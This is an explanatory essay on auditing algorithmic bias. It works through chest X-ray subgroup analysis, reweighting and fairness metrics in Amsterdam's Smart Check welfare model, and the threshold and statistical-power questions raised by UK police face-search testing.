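A subgroup's description can mislead if most patients who fit it are unlike those in the subgroup. In group A0, which Bissoto and colleagues associate with men who have a high body mass index, the model finds only 10% of enlarged hearts. They suggest that hospitals could flag patients with these characteristics for a doctor to assess. But the model's sensitivity is 0.48 for men and 0.47 for morbidly obese patients, close to the overall 0.47. Sensitivity could still be lower for heavy men, whom the study does not list as a labelled subgroup,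 but the width of A0's confidence interval implies that the group has only about 35 images of enlarged hearts. A hospital should test the model on all its heavy male patients before it adopts such a rule, because most of them may not resemble the images in A0.

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested how often people make this sort of mistake. The researchers showed 15 computer science students groups of everyday photographs in which a model had failed to spot an object, such as a train or a piece of broccoli. The students described the kind of photograph they thought the model did poorly on. The researchers then gathered new photographs matching each description and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy for that object.

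| Source of the group | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| DOMINO, a clustering method | 73% |
| PlaneSpot, another clustering method | 49% |
| Errors chosen at random | 35% |

Bissoto and colleagues used a simplified form of DOMINO, the only method that did significantly better than randomly chosen errors. Even with DOMINO, more than a quarter of the descriptions were wrong. When a group came from one of the two clustering methods, the three students who saw it all agreed on what it showed only 25% of the time. Descriptions that fitted most of the photographs in a group were no more likely to be correct than those that fitted fewer. Johnson and colleagues suggest this is because the software looks for errors and can pick out the failures from a larger set of similar photographs that the model mostly handles well. Radiologists know far more about X-rays than these students did about the model's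 photographs, but the differences between X-rays are also harder to see.

Clusters are more useful as a guide to what to label next. Olesen and colleagues clustered the results of a model for detecting atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and noticed wires from heart monitors in many of the images. They labelled 100 X-rays from each of the best and worst clusters. Among patients without atelectasis, the wires appeared in 95% of the X-rays in the worst cluster and 10% in the best, which suggests that the model relied on the wires as a sign of disease. Reaching this hypothesis took a few hundred labels, but an auditor would still need to test the model on X-rays from outside those clusters, both with and without wires.

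Bissoto and colleagues followed up one of their groups, A10, in a similar way. They saw many pacemakers in its X-rays. They then retrained the model to do better on its worst-performing group, using membership of A10 as the label, and tested it on 200 X-rays that other researchers had checked for pacemakers. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on the pacemaker cases. With so few images, each figure is uncertain by about 6 points or more either way, so the improvement may be due to chance.

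### When the best possible model has a gap

A gap that an auditor has confirmed on new images may still not be a fault in the model. The best possible model would give each patient the true probability of the condition, given the information the model receives. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even this model generally performs unequally when groups differ in their mix of cases.

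For example, the heart looks larger in an X-ray taken from the front, as bedside X-rays usually are, than in one taken from behind. If 20% of patients whose bedside X-ray shows a slightly large heart have an enlarged one, and nothing else in the image distinguishes them from the rest, the best answer is always "not enlarged", which is wrong for one in five of these patients. Any model will then give more wrong answers for a group with more of these X-rays.

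An auditor can check whether the mix of cases explains a gap by giving both groups the same mix. In the made-up example below, a model correctly classifies 95% of standing X-rays and 80% of bedside ones, regardless of the patient's age, but a larger share of older patients' X-rays are taken at the bedside.

| | Younger patients | Older patients | Younger patients, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing X-rays, correct/total | 760/800 | 285/300 | 285/300 |
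| Bedside X-rays, correct/total | 160/200 | 560/700 | 560/700 |
| Accuracy | 92% | 84.5% | 84.5% |

The gap is 7.5 percentage points. To produce the last column, the auditor weights each of the younger patients' standing X-rays by 300/800 = 0.375 and each of their bedside X-rays by 700/200 = 3.5. This gives the younger group the same mix of standing and bedside X-rays as the older group, and the gap disappears.

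If the model were right about only 70% of older patients' bedside X-rays, its overall accuracy for older patients would be 77.5%. Its reweighted accuracy for younger patients would still be 84.5%, leaving a 7-point gap that the type of X-ray could not explain.

Pfohl and colleagues mainly use a different comparison, reweighting the whole population to match the subgroup's mix. This avoids the very large weights that can make results unstable. However, the whole population includes the subgroup, so this comparison can hide much of the gap if the subgroup is large. In this second example, their method would find a gap of only 1.6 points, because older patients account for 700 of the 900 bedside X-rays.

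Adjustments of this kind have had mixed results on real X-rays. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) examined a model that can label an X-ray "no finding". A false positive for this label is a sick patient labelled healthy. At one hospital, the false positive rate was 23% for Black patients and 20% for white patients. When Glocker and colleagues resampled the test images so that racial groups had the same size, similar ages and equal base rates, both rates were 20%. A gap remained in the model's sensitivity to fluid around the lungs, which was 71% for Black patients and 77% for white patients before resampling, and 72% and 78% afterwards.

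A simpler adjustment is to compare patients within one hospital, so that differences between hospitals aren't mistaken for differences between patients. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) did this for 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals. No model had a significant difference in AUC between racial groups at either hospital. But when all patients shared one threshold, false positive rates differed significantly between racial groups in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other, by a median of 12 and 6 percentage points respectively.

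Both results can be true if a model ranks patients equally well within each group but gives one group higher scores overall. The results for Black patients in Bissoto and colleagues' study fit this pattern. The AUC is 0.86, the same as for all patients, but sensitivity is higher (0.60 against 0.47) and specificity is lower (0.89 against 0.94). An auditor who sees this should check the threshold before asking the developers to retrain the model.

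### When an adjustment hides a harm

Reweighting can show that bedside X-rays account for a gap, but it cannot show whether the model handles those X-rays as well as it should. Suppose the developers in the first example had trained their model on too few bedside X-rays, and a better model would classify 93% of them correctly instead of 80%. Accuracy for older patients would rise from 84.5% to 93.6%, and the gap would shrink from 7.5 points to 1, but the reweighted comparison would show no gap for either model. Pfohl and colleagues give the same warning about models that fit their data poorly, including models trained on too few examples from one group.

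Chest drains caused this problem in a real dataset. Olesen and colleagues found a significant difference in AUC between men and women for pneumothorax, which was no longer significant once they gave both sexes the same share of drains. The adjustment helped find the cause of the gap, which was that the model relied on drains when it should not have used them at all. But an auditor could conclude from the adjusted result that the model treats men and women alike, and approve it despite this fault.

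The mix of cases can also result from unequal care. If a hospital more often examines one group with old equipment that produces blurred images, adjusting for image quality may remove the gap from the figures, while patients in that group still receive more wrong results. The unadjusted figures show which groups receive more wrong results, so an audit report should include them alongside the adjusted ones. Neither set will reveal a problem with the labels, such as a prediction target that misrepresents one group's needs.

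One way to tell a hard case from a bad model is to give the same images to another reader. In the hip fracture audit, radiologists had also done slightly worse on patients over 80, which suggested that those cases were harder. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models* (Kale and Bajwa, 2026) compares models that answer written questions about X-rays. Kale and Bajwa balanced the cases in advance by choosing 72 images for every combination of two sexes, three age bands, seven conditions and the presence or absence of the condition, or 6,048 in total. Two of the models, Qwen2.5-VL and HuatuoGPT-Vision, found none of the 432 cases of pneumothorax. A third, Lingshu, found 67% of them, although its developers had built it from Qwen2.5-VL. Most of the images therefore contained enough information to make the diagnosis, which the other two models failed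 to use.

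## Choosing a fairness measure for Amsterdam's welfare model

Unlike a chest X-ray model, which does harm mostly by missing disease, a model that selects people for fraud investigation does harm mostly by flagging people who have done nothing wrong. Auditors can count those wrong flags in several ways, and which group appears worse off may depend on the method. Amsterdam's city government had to choose a method when it built Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications for closer review.

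City staff tested the model for bias, and journalists later repeated much of the work. As Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains, European privacy law kept the city from handing over applicants' records. The newsroom therefore sent its tests to the city, which ran them on the real data and returned totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* calls this arrangement a first, to its reporters' knowledge. The method requires some trust. The city also could not exactly reproduce its own earlier results, although the conclusions stayed the same.

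### What the city built

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can refer it to investigators, who may ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted its Smart Check model to take over the first check, refer fewer people to investigators, and be right about a larger share of them. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping people out of debt rather than catching as many fraudsters as possible, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city expected to spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

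The model gave each application a risk score based on 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. Applications that scored above 0.56 went for further investigation. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid inputs, such as postcodes, that could stand in for ethnicity. They used an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how each input affects the score.

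They trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. Caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate, so the model could learn their prejudices along with their expertise. The cases also differed from ordinary applications, since more than half were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. The city admitted that the label itself was open to interpretation. No later check can settle whether an application deserved a closer look, in the way that surgery or another scan can usually establish whether a hip was broken.

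### Which group was worse off

Lighthouse Reports published four measures for the city's original model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |

Out of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, the model flagged 346 and was wrong about 137 of them. Out of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, it flagged 530 and was wrong about 177. A flag on a Dutch applicant was therefore more likely to be a mistake, but non-Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged because the model flagged them much more often.

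The city decided to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the harm of unjustified investigations evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate as too narrowly focused on the efficiency of the model's predictions. This seems right for a tool of this kind, since a low false discovery rate saves investigators time but does little for a group that the model flags constantly.

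The false positive share is also easier to measure than the false positive rate. Auditors only have to check the flagged applications and count everyone in the group. To calculate the false positive rate, they also have to estimate how many unflagged applications were in order, which means investigating a sample of people whom nobody suspects.

But wrongly flagging an equal share of each group can still be unfair to people whose applications are in order. The published figures imply that 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch applicants did not warrant investigation. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of each group, the false positive rate would have been 34% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch applicants, because a smaller share of the non-Dutch group had applications in order. This gap nearly disappears when few people in either group warrant investigation. If only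 5% of Dutch and 8% of non-Dutch applicants did, for example, wrongly flagging 13.7% of each group would give false positive rates of 14.4% and 14.9%. The choice between the two measures therefore mattered much more in data like the training cases than it would among ordinary applicants.

The objection that the city should not score applicants at all applies to both measures. The Participation Council, an advisory group that included welfare recipients, persuaded the city to drop age and some other inputs but wrote in March 2022 that the experiment should end. It argued that screening every applicant with an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Amsterdam's elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, long after the developers had chosen a measure. That October, the city's executive agreed that high-risk systems should be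 submitted to it for approval, in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), a reply to the city's audit office about algorithms in general.

### Why the measures disagree

One equation links the false positive rate to the false discovery rate. Take a group of *n* people with base rate *p*. The number of true positives is sensitivity × *p* × *n*, and the number of false positives is FPR × (1 − *p*) × *n*. The false discovery rate gives the ratio between them, because false positives ÷ true positives = FDR/(1 − FDR). Substituting and dividing by (1 − *p*) × *n* gives

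FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [FDR/(1 − FDR)] × sensitivity.

The base rates and sensitivities for Amsterdam can be calculated from the published measures. For Dutch applicants, dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share who did not warrant investigation, 13.70/25.86 = 53.0%, so the base rate *p* is 47.0%. The model flagged 34.58% of all Dutch applicants. Subtracting the 13.70% it flagged wrongly leaves 20.88% flagged correctly, which gives a sensitivity of 20.88/47.0 = 44.4%.

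| | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Non-Dutch ÷ Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p*/(1 − *p*) | 0.888 | 1.482 | 1.67 |
| FDR/(1 − FDR) | 0.656 | 0.500 | 0.76 |
| Sensitivity | 0.444 | 0.592 | 1.33 |
| Product (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% | 1.70 |

The products necessarily match the published rates, because two of the three factors come from those rates. As a more independent check, the share flagged times the false discovery rate should equal the false positive share, and it does for both groups.

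The last column shows the source of the disagreement. The lower false discovery rate among non-Dutch applicants reduces their false positive rate by about a quarter, but their higher base rate and the model's higher sensitivity for them raise it by more. Even if the model had been equally sensitive for both groups and equally reliable when it flagged someone, the difference in base rates would have made the false positive rate 1.67 times as high for non-Dutch applicants.

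The base rate here is the share of each group that city staff labelled as worth investigating. If staff were too quick to apply that label to non-Dutch people, part of the difference in base rates comes from labelling errors, and some of the flags counted as correct were wrong.

### What the impossibility results rule out

Alexandra Chouldechova's 2017 theorem follows from the equation. If two groups have different base rates and a classifier has the same false discovery rate in both, it cannot also have the same false positive rate and the same sensitivity in both. The exceptions are classifiers whose flags are all correct or all wrong.

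In 2016 Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result about risk scores, before anyone applies a threshold. They considered three conditions:

- Within each group, a score means what it claims to mean, so that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 have the condition.
- People who have the condition get the same average score in both groups.
- People who lack the condition get the same average score in both groups.

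All three conditions can hold only if the base rates are equal or the scores predict perfectly. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *y* the average score of its members who have the outcome being predicted, and *x* the average score of those who don't. Under the first condition, a group's scores must average out to its base rate, so *py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*, which gives *x* = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × (1 − *y*). Two groups with different values of *p* can share the same *x* and *y* only if *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that the three conditions can come close to holding only when the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

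The theorems show that certain gaps cannot all be zero when base rates differ, but all of them can still shrink. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the result when it writes that, under this condition, reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. Suppose a better model had a sensitivity of 60% for both groups, and false positive rates of 20% for Dutch applicants and 25% for non-Dutch ones. With Amsterdam's base rates, every gap in the published table would narrow.

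| Gap, non-Dutch minus Dutch | Original model | Better model (made up) |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 points | 7.1 points |
| False discovery rate | −6.3 points | −5.4 points |
| False positive share | 4.0 points | −0.5 points |
| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 5.0 points |

The theorems do not include the measure the city chose. A model could flag 40% of each group and be wrong about 35% of the people it flagged in each, which would make the false positive share 14% in both. Three of the four measures would then be equal despite the different base rates, and only the false positive rate and the sensitivity would have to differ. If one gap widened as another closed, an auditor should therefore not accept that this was mathematically unavoidable until the developers have tried to make the model more accurate.

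### The first bias test

In May 2022 the city tested the original model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

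The city also checked its caseworkers in the same way, which organisations rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers had the opposite tendencies to the model and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Without this comparison, the city would have known that the model treated groups unequally, but not that it would reverse the existing inequality.

An audit that compares a model with caseworkers should report how many applicants each wrongly flags, as well as the ratio between groups. Suppose caseworkers wrongly flag 3% of men and 4% of women, while a model wrongly flags 15% of each. The model has closed the gap, but both men and women are far worse off because it wrongly flags many more of them.

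### Reweighting the training data

The developers expected the city to cancel the project if they could not correct the bias, so they retrained the model, giving some cases more weight than others. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula for such weights. A case's weight is the number of cases with the same group and label that would be expected if group and label were unrelated, divided by the actual number.

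In a made-up set of 400 training cases, 300 are from people with a Western nationality and 100 from people with a non-Western one. Staff labelled 180 of the cases (45%) investigation-worthy. If the label were unrelated to nationality, 45% of each group would have it.

| Training cases | Actual | Expected | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 120 | 135 | 1.125 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 180 | 165 | 0.917 |
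| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 60 | 45 | 0.750 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 40 | 55 | 1.375 |

Before weighting, the share labelled investigation-worthy is 40% in the Western group and 60% in the non-Western group. After weighting, it is 45% in both, so the cases provide less basis for a model trained on them to link signs of a non-Western background to risk. The smaller group's share moves three times as far because that group has less influence on the average. Amsterdam's weights went in the same directions.

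The reweighted model did well on the city's chosen measure, wrongly flagging almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. In the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, the city told the public that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process "on almost all sensitive characteristics". Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

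The improvement came with a substantially larger gap in the false discovery rate. Flags on Dutch applicants had already been less reliable than flags on non-Dutch applicants. One likely reason the gap grew is that the reweighted model flagged weaker cases among Dutch applicants, and so made more mistakes, while it flagged only the stronger cases among non-Dutch applicants.

The model also had a higher false positive rate for full-time parents than for people without children, and the difference grew after reweighting. A city spokesperson confirmed that the city's bias analysis did not cover whether applicants had children.

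Side effects like this are hard to predict when the model has no nationality input to adjust. Reweighting can change only how the model uses its 15 inputs, and those apply to everyone. If the model gives less weight to earlier benefits because more non-Western applicants have received them, another input, such as the number of registered addresses, may count for more. Anyone who has moved often would then get a higher score, whatever their nationality. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal results by migration background would not guarantee equal results for migrant women, or for migrant women in particular postcodes.

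Ionescu and colleagues measured the drawbacks of reweighting in 3,000 rounds of simulated data, in which the labels were accurate and the model was given each person's group. In one version, a minority group had a base rate of 13.5%, against 10% for everyone else. Reweighting narrowed the gap in missed cases from 10.3 to 2.1 percentage points, but about three-quarters of the improvement came from missing more cases in the minority group, where the share missed rose from 30.7% to 36.8%. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so nobody would have noticed this increase from accuracy alone.

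Those extra missed cases would be the main harm in a disease-screening program, but in Amsterdam the main harm was a wrong flag. The same shift would therefore harm the group whose scores rose, mostly people with a Western nationality. Whether this counts as a harm depends on whether the labels were fair. If caseworkers had been unfairly suspicious of non-Western applicants, lowering those applicants' scores may have corrected an injustice in the training data.

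### The live pilot

The city then piloted the model on nearly 1,600 incoming applications, and its flags could now lead to real investigations. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August 2023, while the city's register entry gives April to July.

The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, although the city had wanted fewer. It was about as likely as the caseworkers to pick out applications that deserved flagging. The gaps by gender and nationality had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were wrongly flagged more often than non-Dutch nationals. Parents were still wrongly flagged more often than people without children.

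Accounts differ on what caseworkers did during the pilot. Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two. These accounts could both be true. According to the Algorithm Register entry, enforcement staff checked each application that the model flagged, but this would not show which ones a caseworker would have flagged without the model. To learn that, the city would have needed caseworkers to screen at least some applications without seeing the model's score.

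### Why the gaps may have reversed

Chance could account for some of the reversal, depending on how many people the model wrongly flagged. Pulitzer Center gives a total for the pilot but no group sizes, so this example assumes 800 applications from men and 800 from women. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.9 to 5.3 percentage points, so the true gap could easily be zero. If the rates were 30% and 36.6%, the ratio would be the same, but the interval would run from 2.0 to 11.2 points and chance would be an unlikely explanation. A figure like "22% more likely" is therefore hard to interpret without the underlying counts.

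The applicants may also have changed. The weights had roughly equalised wrong flags among people who applied in 2021 and early 2022, but the pilot began more than a year later. If the original model would no longer have favoured Dutch applicants by then, the same weights would have put them at a disadvantage. Ionescu and colleagues saw reweighting overshoot with one type of model, a decision tree, whose gap in missed cases between groups went from almost zero to 4.3 points in the opposite direction.

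Amsterdam could test this explanation by running the original model on the pilot applications and having staff check any that only the original flagged. If the original model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants about equally, the reweighting probably caused the reversal. If it still wrongly flagged more non-Dutch applicants, the reweighting had at least shifted the disparity in the intended direction.

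Subjective labels are harder to rule out. A flag counts as wrong when a member of staff decides that the application did not deserve it, so the gaps depend on the reviewers as well as the model. In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, as caseworkers had. Reviewers who were more willing to clear these groups would produce this pattern whether the model or caseworkers did the flagging. But reviewers had found the opposite pattern in the first bias test, so constant leniency cannot be the whole explanation. Different reviewers, or the same ones once investigations had consequences, might have judged the applications differently. The city could have checked by giving two reviewers the same applications, with names, sex and nationality removed, and measuring how often they agreed.

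The threshold is the best explanation for the excess of flags. A threshold of 0.56 may be reasonable for training data in which half the cases deserve investigation, but few ordinary applications do. If the original model had kept its sensitivity of 44.4% and false positive rate of 25.9% in a population with a base rate of 5%, it would have flagged 27% of applicants, and about 92% of those flags would have been wrong. The pilot did not go that badly, since the model's flags were about as reliable as caseworkers', but Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was probably too low. Raising it would have reduced the number of wrong flags. It might also have changed the gaps, because groups can differ in how many people score just above the threshold, but there is no particular reason to expect it would have removed them.

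These explanations are compatible, and the published results do not show how much each contributed. The city could probably have fixed the excess of flags. The reversed gaps were more troubling because the city had no explanation it could test quickly, so it could not know whether another round of reweighting would work any better than the first.

### The decision to stop

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to refine the model but accepted that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". According to the city, the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

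Smart Check was supposed to reduce the number of investigations and target them better, and it did neither. That would have been enough to end the pilot even if the model had treated every group alike. The evidence of bias was weaker, because the bias could partly have been due to chance.

Stopping did not make the process fair, because applications went back to caseworkers, who by the city's own measurements were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, objected that this, too, was a choice to use a biased process. Caseworkers flag far fewer people than the model did, so going back to them may well have reduced the number of wrongly flagged applicants in every group. But the city's executive had acknowledged a few weeks earlier, in its letter to the audit office, that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to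 detect as bias in an algorithm. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

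## Setting a threshold for UK police face searches

A higher threshold might have fixed the excess of flags in Amsterdam's welfare model. British police tried one on the software they use to search custody photographs, but dropped it the following month because they were getting too few leads. The evidence for the higher threshold came from a test commissioned by the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing in England and Wales. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the software, a Cognitec product, and reported the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). An internal audit team could run the same test, and would then face the same decision about the threshold.

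### How a face search works

An officer starts with a picture of an unidentified person, often from a security camera, phone or doorbell. The software scores how similar the face is to each photograph in a database and lists the people with the highest scores as candidates. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photographs, and forces search it about 25,000 times a month. A trained operator checks the candidates by eye and passes any apparent match to an investigator, who is supposed to find other evidence before acting on the match.

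The threshold is the lowest score that puts someone on the list. Without a threshold, the software always lists somebody, even if the person in the picture has never been in custody. Raising the threshold produces more empty lists for such pictures, but it also removes some correct matches, for instance where bad lighting has lowered the score. A wrong match harms someone in the database, who may become a suspect because they look like the person in the picture.

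### What the laboratory found

The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, who were extras from acting agencies or police cadets under 18. The photographs included selfies, phone pictures and formal custody-style portraits. The database contained about 180,000 real custody photographs, with equal numbers of men and women from Asian, Black and White groups.

In 3,513 searches, the database included a portrait of the volunteer. Sensitivity is the share of these searches that returned the right person. In another 3,914 searches, the volunteer was not in the database, and the false positive rate is the share of these that returned at least one person.

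| Threshold | Sensitivity, everyone | False positive rate, everyone | Asian | Black | White | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 2.4% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% | 71.6% |

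At 0.8, the figure for Black volunteers combines very different results for women (9.9%) and men (0.4%). An audit that compared only ethnic groups, or only men and women, would have missed the worst result in the test.

At a threshold of 0.9, the software returned no wrong candidates but missed more of the people it should have found. Sensitivity was 97.9% for Asian volunteers, 91.3% for White volunteers and 86.9% for Black volunteers. As in Amsterdam, closing one gap opened another, although the two gaps cause different kinds of harm. Missing a suspect doesn't harm the suspect but may harm the victim of the crime, and the laboratory's discussion of fairness considers only the people in the photographs.

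### Checking how the report forms its rates

Before calculating anything from a published rate, an auditor should find out which numbers were divided to produce it. The 0.04% rate for White volunteers, for example, cannot be wrong results divided by searches. The 168 White volunteers had about ten searches each, or roughly 1,640 in all, so even one wrong result would have given a rate of 0.06%.

The figure does fit if the laboratory calculated a rate for each person and then averaged those rates. If one White volunteer had one wrong result in 15 searches, that person's rate was 6.7%, and averaging it with 167 zeros gives 0.04%. The report's standard error, which measures how much an estimate would vary with a different set of volunteers, is also 0.04%. This supports the explanation, because the standard error equals the average when only one person has a rate above zero.

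The White false positive rate appears to rest on a single photograph, and the study's most quoted comparison depends on it. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, that at certain settings the system produces false positives for Black women almost 100 times as often as for White women. One more similar false match for a White woman would have halved that ratio but hardly changed the difference between the groups, which is nearly ten percentage points. The difference is therefore safer to report when one group has almost no errors.

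### Several photographs of one person

At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate for Black women has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 4.8% to 15.0%.

Counting searches instead of people would give a narrower interval. The 60 Black women had about 590 searches between them, and using 590 as the sample size in the usual formula for a proportion gives an interval of 7.5% to 12.3%. The formula assumes that the searches are independent, which is wrong here because some faces are much more likely than others to match strangers. If six of the 60 women matched somebody in every photograph and the rest never did, the rate would be 10%, but all 59 matches would come from the same six women.

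An earlier test of different software, made by NEC, on nearly the same volunteers provides direct evidence of such people. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports ten comparisons between different people that scored above 0.6, excluding a pair of identical twins. They came from only four volunteers, one of whom matched five different strangers, and Mansfield could not find out why.

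The standard error of 2.6 points is about what 130 independent searches would give. The extra photographs of each woman added information, but far less than the same number of photographs of different women would have. The same applies to any audit that uses several scans from each patient, CVs from each applicant or calls from each customer.

### When a test finds no errors

The usual confidence interval formula fails at a threshold of 0.9, where there were no false positives. It gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the laboratory proved the software never produces them.

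A better approach is to ask how high the true rate could be without making a clean result very surprising. If each independent trial has a chance *p* of an error, the chance of no errors in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper limit is

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

With 3,914 searches the limit is 0.08%, but that again treats every photograph as independent. Counting people instead gives a limit of 3/401, or 0.7%, for everyone and 3/60, or 5%, for Black women. Even if one Black woman in 20 would match a stranger at least once in a similar set of photographs, the test would have had about a 5% chance of finding no such women. The rate per search would be lower, since most of each such woman's photographs might not match a stranger.

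These limits also apply only to a database of the size tested. Each additional photograph is another chance of a wrong match, and Mansfield treats the false positive rate as proportional to the size of the database when the rate is low. The police database is about 106 times as large as the laboratory's, so a rate of 0.08% in the test could become about 8% in use.

The gap between groups would also change, because most wrong candidates belong to the same group as the person in the picture. If the police database had the same mix as the national arrest figures that the laboratory cites, it would hold about 190,000 photographs of Black women, six times as many as in the test, and about 2.5 million of White women, 84 times as many. False positives would become more common for both groups but rise faster for White women, so the hundredfold ratio would shrink a great deal. The gap might still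 be very large in police use. The test can show that the software is biased, but it can't measure the size of that gap.

### Testing many groups at once

The laboratory called a difference statistically significant if one at least as large would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no real difference. That is reasonable for one comparison, but the report has 12 main ones, six for sensitivity at 0.9 and six for false positives at 0.8, covering sex, ethnicity, age, and men against women within each ethnic group. If none of the gaps were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%.

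The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each comparison here would need a *p*-value (the chance of a difference this large if no real one exists) below 0.0042. The *p*-values for the ethnic gaps in both measures are well below that cutoff, as is the one for the gap in false positives between Black women and Black men. The *p*-value for the difference between all women and all men is above it (0.025), and the one for the difference by age is just above it (0.005).

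The laboratory did not correct for multiple comparisons and wrote that it didn't need to, noting that stricter tests miss more real gaps. Its central finding holds with or without a correction. An internal team that looks at 50 subgroups would be in a weaker position, and should decide which few comparisons it will rely on before seeing the results.

### When a test is too small

The opposite mistake is to miss a real gap, which happens often with a small test. Suppose that 10% of people in one group and 2% in another would have at least one false match. The table shows the results a test would give if the volunteers matched those rates exactly, along with the test's power to detect the gap. The numbers are made up.

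| Volunteers in each group | People with a false match | 95% interval for the gap | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 and 1 | −1.2 to 17.2 points | 40% |
| 150 | 15 and 3 | 2.7 to 13.3 points | 84% |
| 500 | 50 and 10 | 5.1 to 10.9 points | over 99% |

Every row shows the same system with the same gap. With 50 volunteers in each group, the interval includes zero, so an auditor would have to report no significant difference.

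To plan a test, an auditor can turn this around and calculate how many people it needs. For 80% power at the 5% level, each group needs about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

people, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. For 10% and 2% that comes to 135. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number if the rates are otherwise similar. The calculation assumes that the auditor fixes the size of the test in advance rather than stopping when the results look convincing.

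*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) makes this part of the audit itself, because a test too small to detect a gap is not evidence that there is none. In its audit, run on simulated patients with 16 diseases, error rates differed between age groups by up to 11 percentage points on average, and the difference was not significant for any disease. But the smallest gap the test could reliably detect was 33 points. The paper recommends publishing the smallest detectable gap next to every observed one.

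The formula for the smallest detectable gap is only a rough guide. It put that gap at 67 points, but gaps between richer and poorer areas averaged 54 points and were significant for all 16 diseases. The rule doesn't depend on the exact figure, though. An audit report that gives a result of "no significant difference" is incomplete unless it also states how small a difference the audit could have detected.

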